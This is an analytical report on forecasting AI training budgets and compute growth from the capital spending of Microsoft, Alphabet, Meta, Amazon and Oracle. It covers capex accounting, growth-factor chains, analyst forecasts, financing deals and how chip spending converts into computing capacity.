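# Forecasting AI training budgets from the capital spending of large technology companies

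## Why forecasters look at capital spending

Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Since 2023 the largest technology companies have raised their capex steeply, and on earnings calls they attribute the rise to artificial intelligence. Forecasters use these figures to estimate how much computing power ("compute") AI developers will have in the coming years, and therefore how large a model they will be able to train. The method relies on the fact that computing power costs money and that developers have recently made models more capable largely by using more of it in training.

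Most of that money passes through a few companies. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, also counts Oracle as a hyperscaler and estimates that the five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train their own leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power, chiefly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Either way, much of the hardware behind a new model first appears as a purchase in a hyperscaler's accounts.

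Those accounts are useful to forecasters. Listed companies in the United States must report every quarter, and outside auditors check the annual figures but not the quarterly ones. Most hyperscalers also publish forecasts of their own spending, called guidance. Epoch AI adds together two items from the filings, cash purchases of property and equipment and new finance leases (long leases that accounting rules treat much like debt-financed purchases), and fits a growth trend to the total. The trend was 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

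AI developers publish no comparably regular figures on training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had to reconstruct costs from chip counts, hardware prices and training times, and to estimate these inputs where developers kept them secret. Disclosure has improved a little since. Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for a sale of shares, in October 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had gone public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow next year, so investors will see more compute bills than before. But a bill for all computing is very different from a training budget, and spending commitments differ from both. Mowshowitz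 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly ninety times its compute and infrastructure expense for those six months.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Headlines about "AI spending" can refer to several quantities of very different sizes. The capex figure below comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, the next two from Epoch AI's article on frontier labs, and the last from Cottier and colleagues. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

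| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | A year's spending on assets that last for years | Nearly $500 billion (five hyperscalers, 2025) |
| Stock of computing power | Chips in operation at a given moment | Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents (world, end of 2025) |
| Yearly compute bill | What one developer pays for the use of chips | $16 billion (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Cost of a final training run | Hardware value and energy consumed by the run that produces a released model | $40 million (OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023) |

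Training runs have become much more expensive since GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the cost of the computing for a leading model was reaching hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. The five companies' capital spending that year was still on the order of a thousand times the cost of one such run.

An example with invented prices shows where part of the gap comes from. A cloud company buys a cluster of AI servers for $100 million and expects to use it for five years. The full price counts as capex in the year of purchase, but spread evenly over five years, the hardware costs $20 million a year. After adding electricity, space, staff and a profit margin, the company rents the cluster to an AI developer for $30 million a year. If the developer spends three months on a final training run and the other nine on experiments and serving customers, the run costs $7.5 million. Treating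 the $100 million of capex as a yearly training budget would therefore overstate that budget by a factor of about 13.

For real hardware the factor can be larger. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they assign to the run itself. Their method is to charge a run for the value its chips lose while the run occupies them. Better chips keep arriving, so old ones lose value; the authors set the rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its price after twelve months. In simplified form:

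amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours of training ÷ 8,760 hours in a year) × 0.32

By this formula, $800 million of new hardware loses about $21 million in value a month, and the paper adds the cost of electricity to that. The paper also prices the same kinds of run at public cloud rates. Those estimates are about twice as high on average, and the paper considers them too high because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The purchase price is the right figure for how much capital someone has to raise before a run can start, while the amortized cost is the better guide to how much of a developer's budget is spent on training a model.

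### The chain of growth factors

To go from filings to training runs, a forecaster can skip most of these conversions and work with growth rates. Each factor in the chain is the ratio of next year's value to this year's:

**training compute growth = capex growth × change in the AI share of capex × price-performance growth × change in the frontier developers' share × change in the share used for final runs**

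Price-performance is the computing capacity bought per dollar. Frontier developers are the companies or divisions that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. Capex growth can be calculated from company filings, but the companies do not report the AI share of capex. Price-performance has a long public record. Outsiders estimate the two remaining shares from scattered disclosures, leaks and press reports.

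Epoch AI's article puts annual growth at a factor of 1.7 for capex and 1.3 for price-performance. It also works through a case in which the two leading developers quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a factor of 1.33. If the AI share of capex and the share of computing power used for final runs stay constant, multiplying the three factors gives growth of roughly 2.9 times a year. But the computing power in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's 2030 report, which is 1.4 to 1.7 times the calculated rate. Perhaps companies are shifting more of their capex to AI, or chips are improving faster than 30% a year, or final runs are using a larger share of developers' computing power. The fourfold trend may also have slowed, which would be hard to detect because public data on closed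 models thin out after early 2025.

Small errors matter because they multiply. If five factors are each 10% too high, their product is 61% too high. If that error compounds yearly, the forecast is about four times too high after three years.

The chain leaves out two things that affect a training run, its length and its hardware utilization. The same chips do twice as much work in four months as in two, with no change in capex. Cottier and colleagues cite training times growing by a factor of 1.2 a year, which would account for a good part of the gap above, but the 2030 report suggests that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Better software can raise hardware utilization, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves, without any new chips.

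Capex is also a flow, measured in dollars per year, while computing power is a stock built up from several years of purchases. As long as capex grows at a steady rate, the stock grows at the same rate and the chain works. When capex growth changes, the stock's growth rate adjusts more slowly. If capex had risen by 70% a year for a long time and then stopped rising, the chain would imply that spending added no growth in computing power. But purchases in the first flat year would add 41% to the accumulated total, and those in the second another 29%, before counting better chips or subtracting retired ones. The chain is therefore least reliable when capex growth changes, which is when forecasters would most like to use it.

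### How earlier forecasts set the spending term

Forecasters needed a figure for spending before company filings showed an AI boom. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as "Bio Anchors". It estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. One of its inputs was "willingness to spend" on the largest training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra assumed this spending would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double roughly every two years, to about $100 billion in 2040.

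She based the 2040 figure on company finances. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, their market value was about ten times that, and they could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value. A project costing hundreds of billions therefore looked feasible by 2040. She assumed the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run. She capped long-term spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

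Hadshar compares this with a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction contests, answered a similar question. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this figure would then double every 8.4 years. Many of them had taken current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. GPT-4, which cost an estimated $40 million to train, came out within half a year of the tournament's close.

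Cotra did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges her forecast of spending growth nearly right and attributes her late date for transformative AI mostly to a low estimate of algorithmic progress. Her growth forecast was about right through 2025. She expected a training run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of $1 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 2.2 to 2.7 times a year, and the rate Cottier and colleagues later measured falls within that range. Her 2025 figure was probably a few times too high on an amortized basis, and she had become less confident of it in 2022, after technology shares fell. After 2025 she expected spending to double every two years, or grow 1.4 times a year, which is slower than the hyperscalers' capex is growing now. Her 1% ceiling still stands, since it applies to a single training run, whereas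 the $1 trillion annual rate that Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, is a total.

By 2024 there were enough models to measure a trend instead of assuming one. That April, Fortune (2024) quoted Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimating the growth in costs from the growth in compute. He said training compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency gains of 1.3 times offset some of that, so costs were roughly tripling. The fuller study by Cottier and colleagues covered 41 models that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, and found that amortized cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Extended from GPT-4, that trend reaches $1 billion at the start of 2027. It gives about $360 million for September 2025, which agrees with the "hundreds of millions" in the 2030 report. This is weak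 confirmation, because the report draws on much the same evidence and the billion-dollar date is only now arriving.

Epoch AI's long-range reports treat spending more as a condition than as something to predict. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), for example, estimated the largest training run that each physical bottleneck would allow. It noted that whether developers would go that far depended on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but left a thorough analysis of that decision out of scope. The hyperscalers together have since put that much into capital spending every year, though the money covers every use of their data centers, not a single training run.

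*What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, extends existing trends. It projects that training costs will keep growing two- to threefold a year, that the largest cluster of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, and that developing an individual model will cost billions on an amortized basis. The cluster and model costs are consistent, because at the depreciation rate of Cottier and colleagues, a two-month run on $200 billion of new hardware uses up about $11 billion of its value. Owen uses capital spending only as a check on the projection, noting that companies' spending plans looked consistent with continued scaling until at least 2028. One developer's budget has so far grown faster than his trend. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its planned compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about triple the 2025 figure.

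None of these works begins with capex and ends with a training budget, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published one that does. It covers the steps in between separately, in datasets on chip sales, chip owners, chip users, and the models that developers train. Its article on frontier labs covers the most steps, but stops before the training run. In it, Epoch AI translates 70% growth in spending into two- to threefold growth in computing capacity, then estimates how much of the world's capacity the leading developers use, warning that these estimates are more tentative than its standard data. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reaches training runs but starts from chip production rather than company accounts. A forecaster who wants to get from a company filing to a training run therefore has to combine these steps.

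## From company filings to a spending forecast

Epoch AI builds its capex series from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies attach machine-readable labels (XBRL tags) to the numbers in these reports, so a program can extract the same accounting item from every filing. For each company and quarter, Epoch AI extracts cash purchases and new finance leases and adds them to get total capex. A company records a finance lease in full when the lease begins, even though it pays over many years.

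Companies define capex differently, so the figures they announce on their earnings calls can't simply be added up. Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes the principal it repays on existing leases, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. If each of the four began a $10 billion lease today, Microsoft's figure would rise by $10 billion at once, Meta's would rise a little every quarter for years, and the other two would not change. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced capex of $45.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts its cash purchases at $39.4 billion.

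Meta and Oracle do not use the exact tag for new finance leases, so Epoch AI estimates these leases from the leased assets on the balance sheet and may miss some. Where a filing gives only a total for the year to date, Epoch AI subtracts the earlier quarters. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its quarters match calendar quarters. Oracle's ends in May, so Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, September to November counts as the fourth quarter.

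Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals by ordinary least squares:

ln(capex) = a + b × t

Here t counts quarters, from the second quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The scale also gives a 5% error in 2023 the same weight as a 5% error in 2025, even though the dollar amount is smaller. The fitted slope b is about 0.136, which means growth of 14.5% a quarter, or 72% a year.

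The 90% confidence interval runs from 66% to 78%. It is narrow because the eleven points lie close to a line, and it covers only uncertainty about the slope, which Epoch AI assumes is constant. Annual totals suggest that growth has been speeding up. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, so annual growth rises from 56% to 73% to 87%. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI begins just after the release of GPT-4, when spending was in a slight dip. Vanguard's totals grew 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but only 38% a year from 2022 to 2025.

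### The trend's record in 2026

In February 2026 Epoch AI projected capex of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. If capex then grows 14.5% each quarter, it will total about $770 billion for 2026. At the same rate, which is equivalent to 72% a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.3 trillion in 2028.

Actual spending in the first quarter was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the forecast missed by less than 1%. But a single quarter is an easy test, because any growth rate between 60% and 80% a year from the same starting level would have produced a figure between $152 billion and $157 billion.

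The later quarters are a harder test of the trend. The figures below for those quarters come from a running count on the blog Platformonomics, not from Epoch AI, and cover four companies, excluding Oracle. The second-quarter figures are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the third-quarter figures and guidance are from its October edition (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Period | Trend, five companies | Four companies, without Oracle |
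|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | $178 billion | Almost $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $203 billion | Over $210 billion |
| Full year 2026 | $770 billion | $720–740 billion (guidance) |

Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) puts the five companies' combined capital spending for the first half at $330 billion, just below the trend of $333 billion. Spending rose above the trend in the third quarter. Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23 billion and free cash flow of minus $5 billion for June to August, so its capital spending was about $28 billion. Adding that to the other four companies' spending gives roughly $238 billion, 17% above the trend.

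Differences in definition probably do not explain the excess. Fitzgerald mostly follows the companies' own figures and adds Amazon's finance leases, which belong in Epoch AI's measure too. Counting only cash purchases for Microsoft would remove about $6 billion from the sum, but the sum omits any new finance leases at Alphabet and Oracle, which Epoch AI would add.

The full year also looks slightly above trend. Oracle seems to have spent about $25 billion in the first half, based on the difference between the Dow Jones and Platformonomics totals. If Oracle's fourth quarter resembles its third, the five companies will reach $800 billion to $820 billion. Fitzgerald's four had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, which is an underestimate because Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers only cash purchases, while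 Fitzgerald's count of its spending so far includes leases.

Companies revise their spending guidance for different reasons, and not every revision reflects a change in plans. In January the four companies' forecasts added up to about $640 billion. Amazon later raised its figure by $20 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, and Alphabet raised its own because it was bringing capacity into use faster. In July Microsoft cut its forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its plans had not changed, because it had decided to depreciate data centers over 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, a lease can qualify as a finance lease by covering most of the asset's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's leases will become operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent and, unlike finance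 leases, do not count as capex.

Epoch AI also leaves operating leases out of its series, because companies report them in less detail and analysts seldom include them. Its data will therefore show a drop of up to $15 billion at Microsoft that does not come from building fewer data centers. Microsoft's further cut in October, to $170 billion, came instead from outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and the company's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

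### What analysts expect

When Epoch AI published its extrapolation for 2026, it noted that company statements and analyst projections pointed to slower growth. Both turned out too low. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast in November 2025 that the top five hyperscalers would spend about $602 billion in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Reuters' consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

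Analysts have underestimated capital spending for several years. According to the investment site I/O Fund, which cites Goldman Sachs data, analysts first expected $253 billion for 2025, and the companies spent $410 billion. The first estimate for 2026 was $284 billion. Dow Jones finds that estimates for fiscal 2027 have risen by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with a usual revision of 33% over more than a decade. Analysts once expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion that year and now expect $301 billion.

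Analysts' forecasts now roughly match the trend for 2026 but fall below it afterwards. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028, with almost no growth from then to 2030. If the trend continued, spending in 2028 would be $2.3 trillion, 1.9 times the consensus figure. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* describes a consensus that rises further, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030. Even so, growth averages only 19% a year, with a sharp slowdown in 2027.

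Even if Vanguard's figure for 2028 proved as far off as the first estimate for 2025, actual spending would be $1.9 trillion, still short of the trend. The flat years deserve little weight as predictions, because few analysts carefully model a company's spending three or four years ahead, and companies give guidance no more than one year ahead. For 2027, Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet only that its capex will "increase significantly". Meta declined to give a figure.

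Other forecasts for 2027 lie in between. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in his forecast will probably spend a total of $1 trillion, an increase of about 37%. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects 60% growth, to more than $1.5 trillion, for nine companies including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce had previously expected 50%.

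The two forecasts differ somewhat less in computing power than these annual figures suggest, because chips bought in earlier years keep working. Spending from 2026 to 2028 totals $4.4 trillion under the trend, 1.4 times the $3.1 trillion in Vanguard's consensus.

### Whether the money can continue

Until 2026, the hyperscalers as a group could pay for their data centers with cash from their businesses. Epoch AI compared their capex with their operating cash flow, this time counting only cash capex, because a new finance lease commits a company to future payments but takes little cash at signing. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continue, capex will equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies' combined free cash flow will reach zero.

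Epoch AI noted that starting the cash-flow fit earlier or later can move the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and that adjusting for seasonal swings, such as Amazon's large holiday receipts, delays it by about a quarter. It also noted that the calculation simply extends both trends, whereas operating cash flow could accelerate if data centers earn more than the companies' older businesses did.

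Capex overtook operating cash flow about when Epoch AI had projected. In the first nine months of 2026, Ehsan reports, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from operations. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) places the crossing in the second quarter, at the early end of Epoch AI's range. Ehsan's figures on dividends and share buybacks imply that operating cash flow rose about 29% from the same months of 2025 and capex doubled, so growth in both sped up, but more for capex.

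Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It expected free cash flow to turn negative around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet and around the third at Meta, but Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's followed in the third, at minus $2.1 billion compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). A single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion included a European fine of $5.2 billion and a build-up of chips for sale to customers. Amazon (2026) shows a longer decline, with twelve-month free cash flow falling from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion even though operating cash flow grew 29%. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the quarter, and Epoch AI's trend does not have it turning negative until 2028.

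All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison, partly because companies pay for a data center upfront but count it against profit gradually, through depreciation. They have also cut payments to shareholders. Ehsan finds that buybacks fell by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Companies are now raising cash instead. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from selling shares and $29 billion from debt, Oracle sold $20 billion of stock, and Microsoft issued its first dollar bonds since 2017. Phillips (2026) explains in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a class of non-voting shares, which it could sell without weakening its founder's control.

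Spending now depends on investors. Phillips makes this point about Meta, whose shares fell 7% the day after it reported results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day, the worst trading day in its history, though disappointing search revenue contributed to the fall.

JPMorgan expects operating cash flow to pass $900 billion in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). If the trend holds, capex would be $1.3 trillion that year, leaving about $400 billion to raise. If cash flow then grew another 23%, the shortfall in 2028 would be about $1.2 trillion. These shortfalls are somewhat too high because the trend includes finance leases, but they show the scale. JPMorgan forecasts that investment-grade bonds will supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, or about $420 billion a year. The 2027 shortfall would take up nearly all of that annual amount, and the 2028 shortfall would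 be almost three times as large as the annual amount.

The trend is still possible. The five companies and SpaceX have a combined market value of about $13.6 trillion (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*), so in principle they could raise $1.2 trillion by selling shares worth 9% of that value. But shareholders who sold Alphabet shares over a quarterly deficit of $9 billion would have to accept an average deficit of about $60 billion a quarter at each of the five companies. S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow at the same six companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029 (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). A recovery by then fits the analysts' flattening path much better than another two years of 72% growth.

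### Spending outside the hyperscalers' accounts

Companies other than hyperscalers can also pay for an AI developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies how Anthropic obtained capacity worth far more than it could afford. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of it in a single deal.

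In that deal, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys the chips and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders on the largest part of this protected debt receive 5.75% interest. Those who lent the remaining $4.5 billion without protection receive 8.5% and are repaid last.

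Separate loans of $15.2 billion finance the data center buildings at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centers for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the risk that Fluidstack fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The best evidence for its view is the $4.5 billion of unprotected debt, because those lenders relied on Anthropic's own credit and the resale value of the chips. Much of the money was also in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped, reaching an annual rate above $47 billion by May 2026.

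Still, suppliers with a stake in the sale back most of the chip debt, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips, and the business of Broadcom and Google at the same time. Lending would also have to grow a great deal. The companies behind the deal want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and at the price of the first deal, the chips alone would require up to $690 billion of lending. The case makes it plausible that developers can finance the next year or two of growth, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028.

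The structure of the deal matters as much to the capex series as its size. Because the vehicle is the buyer, the TPUs appear in no hyperscaler's capex. They would have counted as Google's capex if Google had bought them and rented them to Anthropic.

Meta keeps spending off its books in a similar way. It owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Partners pay the other 80%, or about $33 billion, and Meta will lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. If these are finance leases, they will enter Epoch AI's series all at once when they begin, years after the construction. Operating leases would never enter it. In July Meta announced another such deal, with BlackRock.

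Oracle's customers have begun to pay for chips themselves. According to Oracle's results for the fiscal year that ended in May, customers prepay for or supply $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. Oracle's capex includes the chips it buys with these prepayments but not the chips that customers supply.

Some data center builders are not among the five companies. Klein counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as future ones. He quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company describes plans for its own dedicated data centers and warns that its capital expenditures will increase significantly.

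So far these omissions have not made the series understate growth. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so their capacity grew about 7% a year faster than the world's. Their capex therefore slightly overstated the growth of the world's AI computing power. If developers and special purpose vehicles now buy a growing share of the chips, capex will understate that growth instead, and a slowdown in hyperscaler capex could partly reflect a change in who owns the hardware.

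## From spending to computing power

Capex is an imperfect guide to computing power for reasons beyond hidden ownership. The total includes warehouses, ordinary servers, land and buildings as well as AI chips, and a dollar buys more computing power in some years than in others.

### What a dollar of capex buys

Amazon has the most mixed spending of the five companies because it also builds warehouses and runs a delivery network. OpenCapital's *Property, plant, and equipment additions* breaks Amazon's investment down by business segment. In 2025 its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion of $140 billion, or 69%, up from 65% in the last three quarters of 2024. The quarterly share ranged from 54% in the second quarter of 2025 to 76% in the first quarter of 2026. For the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald gives $51.1 billion for AWS and $78.7 billion for the whole company, which is 65%,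 but he puts the share at over 73%, perhaps using a different total.

The AWS share is only a rough guide to AI spending. AWS also buys servers and storage for ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon allocates its technology infrastructure among segments by usage, so its retail segments include some computing equipment too.

Alphabet gives a more direct breakdown. It told investors that in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Technical infrastructure made up most of its $51.4 billion of capex, so servers and networking came to at most about $33 billion.

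Microsoft's split looks similar. Its physical assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, and a March 2026 analysis by Epoch AI attributed 57% of that growth to IT equipment and 39% to buildings. IT equipment made up a larger share of Microsoft's purchases, because the growth is net of retired assets, most of which were old servers and networking equipment. Epoch AI's figures imply retirements of about $13 billion. If all of that was IT equipment, then IT equipment made up 64% of purchases.

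Epoch AI estimates quarterly spending on AI chips, and its figures for 2025 add up to $196 billion worldwide. If the five companies bought 71% of those chips, matching their share of the world's AI computing power, they spent about $139 billion. That is about 28% of their capex using Epoch AI's total of nearly $500 billion, or 33% using Vanguard's lower total of $416 billion. The true share may be lower, because Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which cost them less. The rest of capex goes to other parts of data centers and to spending unrelated to AI.

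### The AI share

The companies do not disclose the AI share of their capex, as Epoch AI notes. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) therefore assumes that all hyperscaler capex above the 2022 level is AI investment, because the bank's equity analysts believe that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI projects. It then adds AI investment by other companies, including private and foreign ones. Its 2026 estimate is $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States, compared with a consensus of $794 billion for total hyperscaler capex. Two cross-checks, one based on the profits of companies exposed to the AI buildout and the other on government investment and trade data, give similar totals.

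Vanguard's capex totals imply spending of about $160 billion in 2022. The table shows the result of applying Goldman Sachs' subtraction to these totals, alongside Epoch AI's estimates of chip spending, which are in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Capex above the 2022 level | AI chip purchases, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | None | $39 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | About $80 billion | $120 billion |
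| 2025 | $416 billion | About $260 billion | $196 billion |

The subtraction works poorly for the early years. It implies that the hyperscalers invested nothing in AI in 2023, when they were already buying large numbers of AI chips. For 2024 it leaves about $80 billion, and the hyperscalers' share of that year's chips would use up nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for servers and buildings. The companies must have moved part of their existing budgets to AI. The method may also overstate AI investment now, because Amazon reports that customers who adopt AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services, which need ordinary servers.

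Both errors make the AI share seem to rise faster than it did. This method puts it at about 62% of capex in 2025 and 80% in 2026. Even if those figures were right, the share could grow by only another quarter before it reached 100%, so it cannot add much to the growth of computing power for long.

### From dollars to capacity

Epoch AI's growth rates of 70% for spending and 30% for price-performance give

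1.70 × 1.30 ≈ 2.2

so each year's purchases should add about 2.2 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

Epoch AI's chip data show faster growth. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch AI starts with reported revenue from data center computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price to get the number of chips. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents according to how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. On this measure, the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply.

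After three years, growth of 2.5 times a year gives almost 50% more new capacity than growth of 2.2 times a year. One possible explanation for the difference between the two rates is a rising AI share of capex. This fits 2024, when chip spending tripled and capex rose by about half, but not 2025, when chip spending grew 63% (about 67% before adjusting for inflation) and capex grew 73%.

Cheaper in-house chips do not explain much of the gap up to 2025 either, because Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only about 4% of chip spending at the end of 2024 and 5% a year later. Epoch AI finds that the TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit.

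In-house chips may matter more in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter provided 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, twice as much as in the second. That is about 15% of what the industry added in 2025. But Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who will probably pay more than Google does.

The better explanation is that chips improved faster than 30% a year. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that performance per dollar had risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Without the inflation adjustment the rate is 45%, which is the right one to combine with capex because capex is in current dollars:

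1.70 × 1.45 ≈ 2.5

This matches the growth in chip sales. It raises the combined growth factor from 2.9 to about 3.3, which is closer to, but still below, the four- to fivefold growth in training compute.

The match is partly luck, because performance per dollar improved unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300. With spending growing 70% a year, new capacity would grow by a factor of 1.8 a year at the first rate and 3.4 at the second. A longer comparison supports the average, however. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is also roughly 49% a year. A forecaster can therefore use 45% over several years with some confidence, but needs to know which generation of chips buyers will receive to forecast a single year.

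### Additions and the total stock

Developers use all the chips in operation, including those from earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. The stock therefore grew by about 13 million during 2025, and two thirds of it was less than a year old. The growth of the stock in the following year is

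stock growth = 1 + growth of additions × (last year's additions ÷ current stock)

If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will grow 2.7 times, to 53 million. At the same rate of additions growth, the stock would grow 2.6 times in 2027, and its growth would then approach 2.5 times a year. If additions instead stayed at the 2025 level, the stock would still grow 67% in 2026.

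Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so it is too high for a forecast now. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while most chips in the stock are new.

### Payment, delivery and operation

A chip that a company has bought may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler still has to build and ship the server, and installing it in a data center takes further weeks or months. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it reported that installation happened "within weeks."

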